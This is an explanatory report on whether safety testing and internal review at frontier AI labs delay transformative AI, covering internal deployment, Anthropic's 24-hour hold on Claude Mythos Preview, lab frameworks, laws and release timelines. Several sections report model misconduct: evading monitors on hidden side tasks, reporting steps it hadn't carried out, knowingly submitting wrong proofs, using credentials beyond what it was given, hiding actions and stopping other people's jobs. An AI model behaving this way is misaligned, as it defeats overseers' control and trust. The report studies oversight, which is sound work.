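# Would safety testing and internal review at AI labs delay transformative AI?

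## What is the delay, and which date could it move?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They test new models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Each has a safety framework, a written policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before people use it or the lab trains it further. The labs also use their newest models to help build the next ones. Testing interferes slightly with this work, because a lab isn't using a model for research while the model waits for its tests.

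Such waits matter to people who forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters usually ask narrower questions, such as whether a model can do a particular job. A timeline is a forecast of the date by which AI reaches a stated level. If testing and review hold models back, timelines should be somewhat longer than the pace of training alone suggests. The shift could be a few days, too short to notice, or long enough to change someone's plans.

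### The automated AI research worker

An automated AI research worker is an AI system that can do the job of a human AI engineer or researcher. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University, divides that job into two parts. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep long runs from crashing, fix bugs and collect data. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. So far AI has taken over far more of the engineering than of the science.

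No lab claims to have the complete worker. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic grades its own research work on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of that work had reached AL4 by August 2026, where Anthropic's model Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of it had reached AL5. The complete worker is therefore arriving gradually, which makes its arrival hard to date.

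Labs have good reasons to use such a system on their own research before they sell it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment, which means making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They point out that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so automating their work is worth more than automating anyone else's. A company that is ahead can then use the gain to get further ahead. Keeping the system secret also has competitive value. Toner and colleagues add that the people who built a model know what it is good at, and AI research is the work closest to hand. One lab employee at the workshop was using internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments, far more than he could have made himself, for reinforcement learning (RL), training in which a model tries tasks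 and earns a reward for success.

Building a better next model takes fairly routine work. Somebody has an idea, writes a test for it, builds the infrastructure to try it at a larger scale, finds the bugs, and merges whatever works into the main training run. If AI does the coding and checking, the lab can test and merge more ideas before that run begins, and the next model is better. That model can then do a larger share of the same work for the one after it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that a lab could run many copies of an automated researcher in parallel, around the clock, for as long as it has the computing power.

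Computing power also limits the gain. Forecasters use a research speed multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. This multiplier is much smaller than the speed-up that individual researchers feel. In its system card (a lab's published account of how it tested a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, Anthropic reported a survey in which staff estimated their own productivity gain at about 4× (geometric mean). Anthropic estimated the gain for research progress as a whole at under 2×, and thought the individual gain would have to be roughly ten times larger for overall progress to reach 2×.

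Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, makes the gap less surprising. If a share *p* of a process runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole process runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose AI speeds up half of the path to a better model and the other half consists of waiting for experiments to finish on a fixed stock of chips. A fourfold speed-up of the first half makes the whole 1.6 times faster. A fortyfold speed-up makes it only 1.95 times faster. Anthropic reached its estimate by another route, from how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, but the pattern is similar.

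The 4× may itself be too high. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and partly because people are poor at answering such questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a larger poll, of 130 research staff, in which the median answer was again around 4×. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

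### From snapshot to public release

During training, a lab saves versions of the model, called snapshots, which its staff can test or use before training ends. An invented model called Heron illustrates what happens next.

| Date | Event | Who can use Heron | Days since it was fit for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | A snapshot is fit for research work | A handful of testers | 0 |
| 4 March | Internal deployment | The lab's own researchers | 3 (the internal-use delay) |
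| 12 April | Limited release | Forty chosen partners | 42 |
| 1 June | Public release | Any customer | 92 |

The internal-use delay is the time between a model becoming fit for research work and the lab letting it do that work. For Heron it is three days. The lab's researchers had the model for 89 of the 92 days that customers waited for it. Outsiders who had heard rumours of it in March would say that the lab held it back for three months, which is true only for customers. Training may well have continued throughout, with the safety team testing newer snapshots in April while the researchers used the one from March.

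A long gap between internal use and public release is therefore poor evidence of caution, and may even be a sign of the opposite. Toner and colleagues suggest that outsiders should track this gap because a lab that gains a lot from automating its research has a reason to keep its best model internal for longer.

The weak point in the definition is the word "fit". A model becomes fit on the day researchers would have started giving it work if there had been no safety steps. Models also wait for servers, or for an engineer to connect them to the lab's tools, but those waits don't count as part of the delay because they would happen even at a lab with no safety team. In practice the two kinds of waiting overlap, and outsiders rarely learn when a snapshot became fit, so any estimate of a real internal-use delay could easily be off by several days.

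### Three dates that a delay might move

People who argue about whether safety work "delays AI" often have different events in mind. The *capability date* is when a model that can do the stated job first exists at a lab, whether or not anyone may use it. The *speed-up date* is when such models make AI research markedly faster. The *economic date* is when the wider economy has changed as much as the word "transformative" implies.

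The dates need not fall in that order. METR objected that the argument in Anthropic's risk report didn't account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. If METR is right, the speed-up date could come well before the capability date of a complete research worker. Before METR's review came out, Anthropic had already conceded in the Mythos Preview system card that a model with narrow skills might dramatically speed up Anthropic's research without being able to replace most of its researchers, though the company considers this unlikely by default. Some of the disagreement is probably over the difference between "substantial" and "dramatic" acceleration. Anthropic's bar is a doubling of the pace of progress, and a smaller speed-up could still be substantial.

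The gap between the speed-up date and the economic date is harder to judge. Toner and colleagues say it depends on whether systems that are good at AI research can learn other trades from little data, and whether those trades rely on slow trial and error, where each experiment has to wait for the last. Some people at their workshop thought the skills would obviously transfer, while others expected a lag as companies gathered data field by field. Anthropic leans towards a lag, at least for some of the effects. It says that AI that builds its own successors "does not suggest an immediate change in how industrial production occurs", and that even a very intelligent AI can't learn what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed.

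Delaying Heron's public release can push back the economic date without changing when the model first existed. Suppose a forecaster said in 2025 that a model able to do a research engineer's job would exist by 1 March 2027, and Heron's snapshot proves her right. If the lab holds back public release for six extra months, until 1 December, her forecast is still correct. Research inside the lab is much as it was, since the staff have had Heron since 4 March. But a drug company that would have begun rebuilding its work around Heron in June begins in December instead, so the economic date can slip by as much as six months. It slips by less if the company would have spent those months waiting for something else anyway, such as a regulator or a new building.

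If the wait before internal use grows from three days to ninety, Heron's capability date again stays the same, but Heron starts helping with research 87 days later. How much this delays the economic date depends on how much research Heron would have done in that time.

The capability date stays fixed for Heron, but Heron's successor will come later because the lab has done less research towards it. For a capability that is still two or three generations of models away, every wait before then therefore makes the forecast date later.

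### Four causes of delay

Scheduled tests are the most predictable cause of delay, so a lab can shorten the wait by trying them on early snapshots of the model or running several at once. Anthropic's 24-hour hold on wide internal use of Claude Mythos Preview was a delay of this kind.

Policy review and sign-off begin when the test results come in. Someone with authority has to read the results and decide. The time this takes presumably depends on how clear the results are, and they are getting less clear. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of the company's most objectively scored tests, so the company relied on trends and its own staff's impressions.

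With staged access, a lab gives a model to a few users first and to more later. The stages can apply to its own employees as well as to customers. A lab can stage access even if no written policy requires it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for cyber defence instead of selling it generally, and stated that its safety framework did not require this. Counting only the waiting that safety frameworks require would miss that decision.

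Pauses after an incident are unplanned, and nobody knows at the start how long they will last. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused RL training on the latest models it meant to deploy after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Other research continued. A pause in training can move the capability date directly because it delays the model itself, whereas tests, sign-off and staged access delay the use of a model that already exists.

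### What "absent new regulation" covers

This report covers the labs' own rules and decisions, as well as laws already passed, including any parts not yet in effect. Companies already operate under both. Anthropic, for example, calls its main safety framework voluntary and keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties.

Existing laws may cover more of what labs do internally than their drafters intended. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than twenty passed and proposed legal texts on AI from the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could be read in most of them to cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions expressly include internal use. If a regulator adopted the broader reading of a law already in force, the resulting delay would count toward the delay considered here. For now this is mostly a possibility, and Toner and colleagues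 observe that the early transparency laws do not focus on the automation of AI research.

This question covers a pause that labs agree among themselves without a government order. It doesn't cover a new licence for internal use, a compulsory waiting period, a treaty, or the legal duty OpenAI has asked for, which would require companies to track publicly how close they are to self-improving AI.

### What would count as a meaningful delay

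A delay could be measured in days, weeks, months or years, but its significance depends on how uncertain the forecast already is. Stix and colleagues collected forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is generally smarter than humans. Heads and researchers of AI companies gave dates from 2026 to 2030, a spread of about four years. The independent scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton gave dates between 2028 and 2043, a spread of fifteen years, in 2023. These statements are old for this field, and they concern the capability date. Uncertainty about the economic date should be wider, since it includes disagreement about the lag between the two dates.

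The spread is also unlikely to close soon. One camp at the Georgetown workshop expected automation to speed up further automation and lead quickly to very advanced systems, while the other expected a plateau, with people still needed for some of the work. Toner and colleagues concluded that new evidence may not settle the disagreement in advance, because each camp can explain results that seem to favour the other.

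A delay is meaningful here if it moves the date in question by at least a tenth of the forecast's spread. That is about five months if one takes the company dates seriously and a year and a half on the fifteen-year range. The tenth is arbitrary, but delays of days or weeks would fall far short of even half that threshold, and a delay of several years would exceed it on either range. The choice of forecast therefore affects the answer only for delays of months.

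A delay well short of this line can still matter inside the lab. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, doubles about every four months. On that trend, researchers who had to wait three months for a new model would meanwhile be working with one that handles tasks a little over half as long. That would hamper their work, but it is not the same as delaying transformative AI by three months.

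Heron's three days are about 0.2% of the narrower, four-year range. If the extra six months before its public release pushed the economic date back by the full six months, that delay would barely pass the test for someone with the four-year range and would fail it for someone with the fifteen-year range.

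## What must happen before a new model may do research inside a lab?

The 24-hour hold on Claude Mythos Preview was real, unlike Heron's invented three-day wait, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes how it worked. The hold came in the middle of a longer procedure. Most of the other steps happen while the model is still training or after the lab's staff have started using it, so they take up little or no research time.

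### Checks during training

The earliest checks are on the practice environments for RL, because a badly built one can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the Mythos Preview card, describes a main check for rewards that a model could collect without doing the task, and for instructions that don't match what the environment rewards. This check found many faults, which Anthropic fixed, but it missed others, and Anthropic hasn't measured how well it works. A separate check for environments that reward seeking power or resources found nothing worrying. A lab that spent longer on such checks would start training later, which would delay the capability date.

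During training, older models do most of the transcript review. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of the model's practice attempts. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised them and flagged anything odd, and researchers reviewed the summaries at many points during training. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported summaries of about 1.5 million attempts from the final phase of training alone. Claude models read roughly 400 of the transcripts in full, and a person looked at the claims that seemed noteworthy.

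Anthropic also runs an automated behavioural audit. One model puts the new model into invented situations, such as a user asking for help with a crime or an unguarded chance to break a rule, and another model scores its response. The audit took 2,300 sessions for Mythos Preview and about 3,200 for Opus 5. Anthropic repeats it regularly during training. These tests cause no delay if they keep up with the training run.

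Someone then has to decide that a snapshot is ready. Before Mythos Preview, this was the last step. Anthropic let its staff use a snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested that it was capable and safe enough. Early snapshots went straight into agentic tools, in which a model carries out a long task by itself, running commands and editing files. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, is one example.

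Under that practice, the delay to internal use was probably close to zero, though a safety test that finished a day late could have added a day that nobody recorded as a hold.

### The 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview

Anthropic added a step for Mythos Preview because the model was improving so much during training. The company worried that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could act against Anthropic from inside the company's own systems. A model can do more harm with a coding agent's permissions than in a chat window, because it can delete things as well as give bad advice.

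For 24 hours Anthropic kept the first deployable version out of its agentic tools and let only a small testing group use it. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model) ran about a dozen lightweight assessments at the same time. These included:

- a larger run of the behavioural audit, plus a variant in which researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested
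- tests of how well the model could evade safeguards, and of whether it was underperforming on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities
- a measurement of how much reasoning it could do without writing any of it down
- a replay of a week of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff, under monitoring
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal cryptographic keys or model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

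The team combined the findings into a single recommendation, and research leadership reviewed it before Anthropic lifted the block. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

The team finished in a day only because it ran the assessments in parallel. If it had run the same assessments one after another, at a day each, the hold would have lasted nearly two weeks. So the length of a hold is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was.

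The assessments found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing aims of its own, and it refused to help with the thefts even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at finishing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes reported steps it hadn't carried out, and in difficult mathematics it submitted proofs it had identified as wrong. The team recommended going ahead, which fits Anthropic's description of the exercise as a coarse check on the most acute risks, with only two possible answers, go and no-go.

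### What the hold missed

The worst behaviour appeared later, when staff were already using the model widely under monitoring. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In most of these, the model took reckless shortcuts to finish a task. It got around restrictions, accessed credentials staff hadn't meant it to have, and exposed internal material. On rare occasions it tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic concedes that when it first deployed these versions internally, it didn't know how much risk they posed. It changed the training several times in response, and reports no equally severe misbehaviour from the final version.

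Rarity explains part of the miss. If a behaviour turns up independently in a share *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

According to Anthropic, early versions of the model tried to cover up rule-breaking in under 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. At exactly 0.001%, 2,300 ordinary sessions would have about a 2% chance of including such an attempt. A 95% chance would require around 300,000 sessions. An audit should have better odds, since its scenarios are meant to provoke bad behaviour. But Anthropic found that its automated auditor struggles to fake very long working sessions, which were the ones Anthropic was most worried about.

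A longer hold would have given testers a better chance of catching rare failures. It would also have given them time to look past the most blatant failures, which Anthropic thinks the 24-hour limit pushed them toward. But a hold of any length keeps the model away from most of the staff, whose varied everyday work brought the failures out. A lab that wants to see how a model behaves across that work eventually has to let people use it. A week-long hold of the same design could have caused seven times the delay and still missed a good part of what monitored use found.

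Comparing Mythos Preview with older models wouldn't have given a warning either. On tests that isolate a model's own inclinations, every version that Anthropic used looked safer than Opus 4.6. The extra risk came from Mythos Preview's greater skill, and from staff trusting it with harder work and watching it less closely.

Anthropic still considers the hold worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models. It plans to rehearse the tests on an even earlier snapshot, so that faults in the tests don't use up the 24 hours. It also plans to run more of the tests inside the tools that staff use. The rehearsals would happen before the model was ready for research, so they could make the hold more informative without making it longer.

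### What later system cards report

The Mythos Preview card has a section on review before internal use, but the Opus 5 card does not. Neither does Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model sold with two levels of safeguards. A missing section is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the step, because the hold may have become too routine to describe. Anthropic may also have thought a hold unnecessary for Opus 5, which it judged no more capable overall than a model already on general sale. That explanation is less likely for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls its most capable model. Still, its advance over its predecessors was modest compared with the jump that prompted the original hold.

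Monitored internal use, at least, has continued. Anthropic piloted snapshots of Opus 5 with staff before releasing the model. Its monitoring caught attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. Some of these attempts came from unfinished versions, so staff were using the model and supplying evidence about it before its training was over.

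The value of this arrangement depends on the monitor. Anthropic tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without another model noticing, using prompts tuned to get the best performance. In one set of these tests, Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time against the monitor Anthropic used in April. By September, Anthropic had moved to a stronger monitor, and Mythos 5.1 succeeded against it 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. The monitors are improving only about as fast as the models' ability to evade them.

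Anthropic has also tightened the limits on what its models may do. It attributes a fall in reckless actions by Mythos 5.1 to better alignment and stronger controls on destructive tool use. It has since described more thorough monitoring and hardened environments for training and testing. Such controls may delay one researcher by a few minutes when they block a command, whereas a hold keeps the whole model from nearly everyone.

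### A test that depends on internal use

Much of the evidence that decides whether a model can do AI research comes from using the model. Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

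Anthropic concluded that neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had crossed it. In both cases the most important evidence was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it didn't seem close to replacing them. Anthropic can't collect that evidence until the model has been doing research for a while. Measures of acceleration come even later, and Anthropic warns that it would struggle to detect a very recent change.

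Anthropic used to rely on automated research tasks, which a lab can run on a snapshot in advance, because a model that failed them couldn't speed up research much. Most of these tasks are now too easy, like the tests that Mythos Preview outgrew. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of them.

A newer internal test, CoBench, may partly fill the gap. The model gets Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on some past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a full replacement for its research staff would score at least 85%. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. A low score could reassure a lab before it opened a model to its researchers,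 but the lab would find it harder to decide what to do about a score of 80%.

Outside testing doesn't change the order much. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 before its release to customers, and interviewed an Anthropic researcher about their impressions of its performance. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but would noticeably speed up researchers. Testing before release doesn't show that Anthropic's own researchers waited for METR to finish before using the model.

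### What the safety frameworks require

The three labs' frameworks focus mainly on release. The table lists the duties that matter most for internal research use. The OpenAI entries refer to the April 2025 version of its framework, and the Google DeepMind entries refer to the September 2025 version.

| Framework | During training | For internal use | For public release | Minimum wait before internal use |
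|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Tests on several snapshots | Regular risk reports that include internal models | Final decision on thresholds; system card | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards for models at the "Critical" level | Tests for major new agents, even if only staff will use them | Safeguards for models at the "High" level | None |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Regular early-warning tests | Review before large-scale use, once a model reaches an AI research threshold | Review once a model reaches a threshold | None |

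Anthropic publishes a system card with each model it releases and, at intervals, a risk report covering every model it has at the time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2. Without a release to prompt a system card, outsiders learned of the model from the August risk report, which described the position as of 15 July. That report assesses models the lab already has, and publishing it doesn't delay their use.

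OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for models at its High level of danger, and during development as well for models at its Critical level. For AI self-improvement, a model is High if it helps roughly as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The main consequence of reaching High is tighter security against theft, so the model can continue to help with research.

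The Critical threshold is much further along. A model reaches it by matching a superhuman AI research scientist, or by producing a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. That halt would have no fixed end and could easily last longer than all the scheduled tests combined. It would happen only if OpenAI decided that its own model had reached the Critical threshold.

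Google DeepMind comes closest to requiring in writing that a model pass a safety review before it is used for research internally. Its framework calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before the external launch of a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds. In September 2025 the company extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. One of these thresholds concerns AI that has sped up AI progress to around twice its 2020–2024 rate. The requirement doesn't apply to models below the thresholds, and small trials can presumably go ahead during the review.

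None of the three frameworks sets a minimum wait, so a review could take an afternoon or two months and still comply. Anthropic chose 24 hours for one particular model, and said it did so because of what it had seen in training.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". It must also cover the risk that a model in internal use gets around the people overseeing it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

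The developer carries out the review, makes the decision and tells the state afterwards, so none of this amounts to a licence. The law doesn't set how long the review must take. But SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own published framework, with penalties of up to a million dollars per violation, so a 24-hour hold written into that framework would become a legal duty. The same hold promised in a system card is probably much easier to skip, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to leave exact numbers out of the framework.

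New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the California law, and it now requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It does not require developers to get approval before using a model internally.

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that place the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's computing-power threshold, or of learning that it will. The two weeks can begin during training, but the lab doesn't need the Commission's permission to keep working.

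The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. In principle it is stricter than the Act about internal work. Signatories commit to assessing risk throughout a model's life, and to going ahead with development or use only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. A lab that took this seriously might have to withhold a model from its own researchers. Again, the lab itself judges whether the risks are acceptable, and the full report to the EU's AI Office is due around the time the model goes on the market.

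It is unclear whether the Act covers models used only inside a lab. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But according to one of its explanatory passages, a model used only for internal processes may count as being on the market if those processes are essential to a product or service for others. A research model that helps build the next commercial model might fit that description, or it might count as ordinary development. If the Act does cover such a model, the lab would have to provide the EU with assessments and reports, but its researchers could still start work without waiting for official approval.

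## How long have models waited before internal use and before public release?

Neither the law nor the labs' frameworks set a waiting time, so any estimate of actual waits has to rely on dates the labs publish. Labs give exact dates for public releases but rarely say when their own staff started using a model.

The table covers GPT-4, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and critics of faster testing still use it for comparison. A cell is blank if the lab's account of the rollout doesn't give both the start and end dates of the wait. The last column gives the nearest wait with known dates.

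| Model | Ready to internal use | Internal use to limited release | Internal use to public release | Nearest wait with known dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | | | | 195–225 days, from the end of the main training run (August 2022) to public release (14 March 2023) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1 day (ending 24 February 2026) | 42 days (24 February to 7 April 2026) | No public release | 43 days, from the first deployable version to limited release |
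| GPT-6 Astra | | | | At least 27 days, from internal testing (7 August 2026) to limited release (3 September 2026) |

Six of the nine gaps are blank. A seventh has no figure because Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview publicly, and the other two figures come from a single system card. On this evidence, people outside the labs wait weeks or months for a new model, while the only hold before internal use whose length is known lasted a day. A blank does not mean there was no wait. OpenAI also held Astra back from most of its staff, but did not say for how long.

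Three models are a small and probably unusual sample. Anthropic described its hold on Mythos Preview because the step was new, and OpenAI explained Astra's delays after a public incident. Labs publish fewer dates for models with uneventful rollouts, and may publish none for models they never release.

### GPT-4's six months

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. That month, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to test the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023 and released the model on 14 March (Fortune, 2023). GPT-4 was therefore released 195 to 225 days after training ended, depending on the day in August.

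"Training" here must mean the main run, in which the model learned to predict text, because OpenAI kept training GPT-4 for months afterwards. Kahn (2023) interviewed Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, for *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*. Lowe said that OpenAI had spent about six months after the main run making the model safer and easier to use.

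OpenAI's other accounts of those months differ in emphasis. Three weeks after the release, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it had waited over six months to better understand GPT-4's capabilities, benefits and risks. On the launch page, it had described six months of "iteratively aligning" the model and credited that work with better factual accuracy and easier steering as well as firmer refusals.

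Both accounts can be true, because much of the work served both purposes. People rated GPT-4's answers, and OpenAI trained the model to give answers that raters were likely to prefer. This training can teach a model both to refuse to help with a crime and to stop inventing facts. The launch version scored 19 percentage points better than OpenAI's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding invented facts in open-ended answers, and even a company with no interest in safety would have wanted most of that improvement.

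OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, after the six months had begun, and Lowe said that feedback from its users helped to refine GPT-4. So OpenAI was still improving the model, partly for usability, at least three months after the main run ended.

OpenAI was already using GPT-4 internally, in a loose sense, an unknown number of weeks before customers got the model. According to Lowe, the company used GPT-4 to generate simulated conversations, which it then fed back into the model's training. It also used GPT-4 to grade answers for invented content. GPT-4 was far from able to automate a researcher's job, so OpenAI probably lost little research time even if some of its staff had to wait for access.

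### Shorter tests in 2025

Two years later, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers were worried about how fast OpenAI was moving. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and groups assessing OpenAI's models had recently been given only days, and that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers sometimes got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

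That comparison probably exaggerates the change. GPT-4's six months included much training and product work, whereas the later figure counts only the time testers had with a model. A fairer comparison would need the number of days GPT-4's testers spent testing, which OpenAI hasn't given in its account of the work.

OpenAI responded that it had become more efficient, pointing to automated tests, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The site also reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, but it doesn't explain why testers would have fewer resources, and some discoveries take time however many machines are running. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, dangerous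 capabilities in GPT-4 surfaced two months into testing, so a tester with less than a week might well have missed them.

In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*, METR says on the record that it evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in "a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. METR expected that it could have gotten better performance from the model with more effort. This supports the claim of hurried testing for one model, though METR didn't say that OpenAI had generally allowed more time for testing in the past.

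The dispute also covered the testing of snapshots, or unfinished versions of a model. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test one version and release a later one, and OpenAI replied that the versions it tested were nearly identical to the final models. Tests of a snapshot are less reliable the more the model changes afterwards. GPT-4's launch version was much more likely than its early version to refuse harmful requests, and Mythos Preview's final version behaved better than its early ones. In both cases the lab had reduced the bad behaviour through training, so a test of an early version would have made the final model look more dangerous than it was. Later training could also add a dangerous skill that a test of the snapshot would miss.

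The main lesson from 2025 is that the length of GPT-4's wait is a poor guide to later waits, because labs can shorten testing when they want to launch sooner.

### Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic was still adjusting Mythos Preview's training during the 42 days between its internal use and limited release. It also shared earlier versions with some outside pilot users before the partner programme began on 7 April, so those users waited less than 42 days.

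There is no matching figure for a public release. The 105 days from 24 February to Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June don't measure how long Mythos Preview waited, because Fable 5 is a different model and the period would include whatever time Anthropic spent building it.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had cyber abilities at its Critical level. OpenAI had working versions of Astra by then, but it didn't say when staff had begun using them for their own work. It released the model on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying customers and developers to follow "in the coming days". Astra's limited release was therefore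 a short stage before a public one, whereas Anthropic planned only a limited release for Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hold before internal use that resembles Anthropic's. OpenAI required Astra models to pass new alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before most staff could use them as coding agents. It also paused any work with Astra that didn't meet its new security rules until the work complied. Two leading labs have now held models back from their own staff in this way, but only the length of Anthropic's hold has been published.

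### Separating review from everything else

Between internal use and public release, a lab may be training the model further, building the product around it, looking for chips to run it on and planning the announcement while the safety team reviews it. The delay due to review is only the time between when the lab would have released the model without review and when it actually did.

If the safety work and the other work run side by side, this difference is easy to write down. Let *S* be the day when the safety work ends and *P* the day when everything else is ready. The model comes out on whichever day is later, so the delay due to review is

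max(0, *S* − *P*)

Suppose Heron's safety team works from 4 March, when the lab's researchers get the model, until the public release on 1 June, while the product team finishes on 20 May. The safety work takes 89 days but delays the release by only 12. If the product team also needed until 1 June, or if the chips to serve millions of customers arrived only then, the safety work would cause no delay.

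Outsiders seldom know *S* or *P*, but they can often put limits on them. Safety work that held up a release must have ended by the release date, and everything else can't have been ready until the lab finished the work it would have done anyway. Review could therefore have added at most the time between the last clear sign of that other work and the release. Showing that review added any delay requires evidence that the lab was otherwise ready, such as a statement that it postponed a launch for safety reasons.

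The formula can understate the delay if safety work also slows other work, for example by taking engineers away from the product. *P* is then later than it would have been without a review.

Review delayed GPT-4 by at most 225 days, the whole period between the end of its main training run and its release. The actual delay was clearly shorter. Even OpenAI's expert testers struggled to use the model as it came out of that run, so the company could hardly have sold it in August. If OpenAI would have waited for lessons from ChatGPT anyway, the other work can't have been done before December, which leaves at most about three and a half months for review. That limit is uncertain, because a hastier company might have skipped those lessons and launched in the autumn. OpenAI said it waited in order to understand the risks, which suggests that review added some delay, though perhaps only a few weeks.

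For the limited release of Mythos Preview, review can have added at most 42 days, and Anthropic hasn't said that the partner programme was ready any earlier. The days that Anthropic spent on further training can't all be subtracted from that figure, because it changed the training partly in response to reckless behaviour, so some of those days count as safety work. But the behaviour was also partly a product problem that paying customers would want fixed. For example, when a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it shut down all the similar jobs that other people were running.

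Astra is the clearest case of a lab deliberately postponing a release. In *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Axios quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over "the past several weeks" while it strengthened and tested safeguards.

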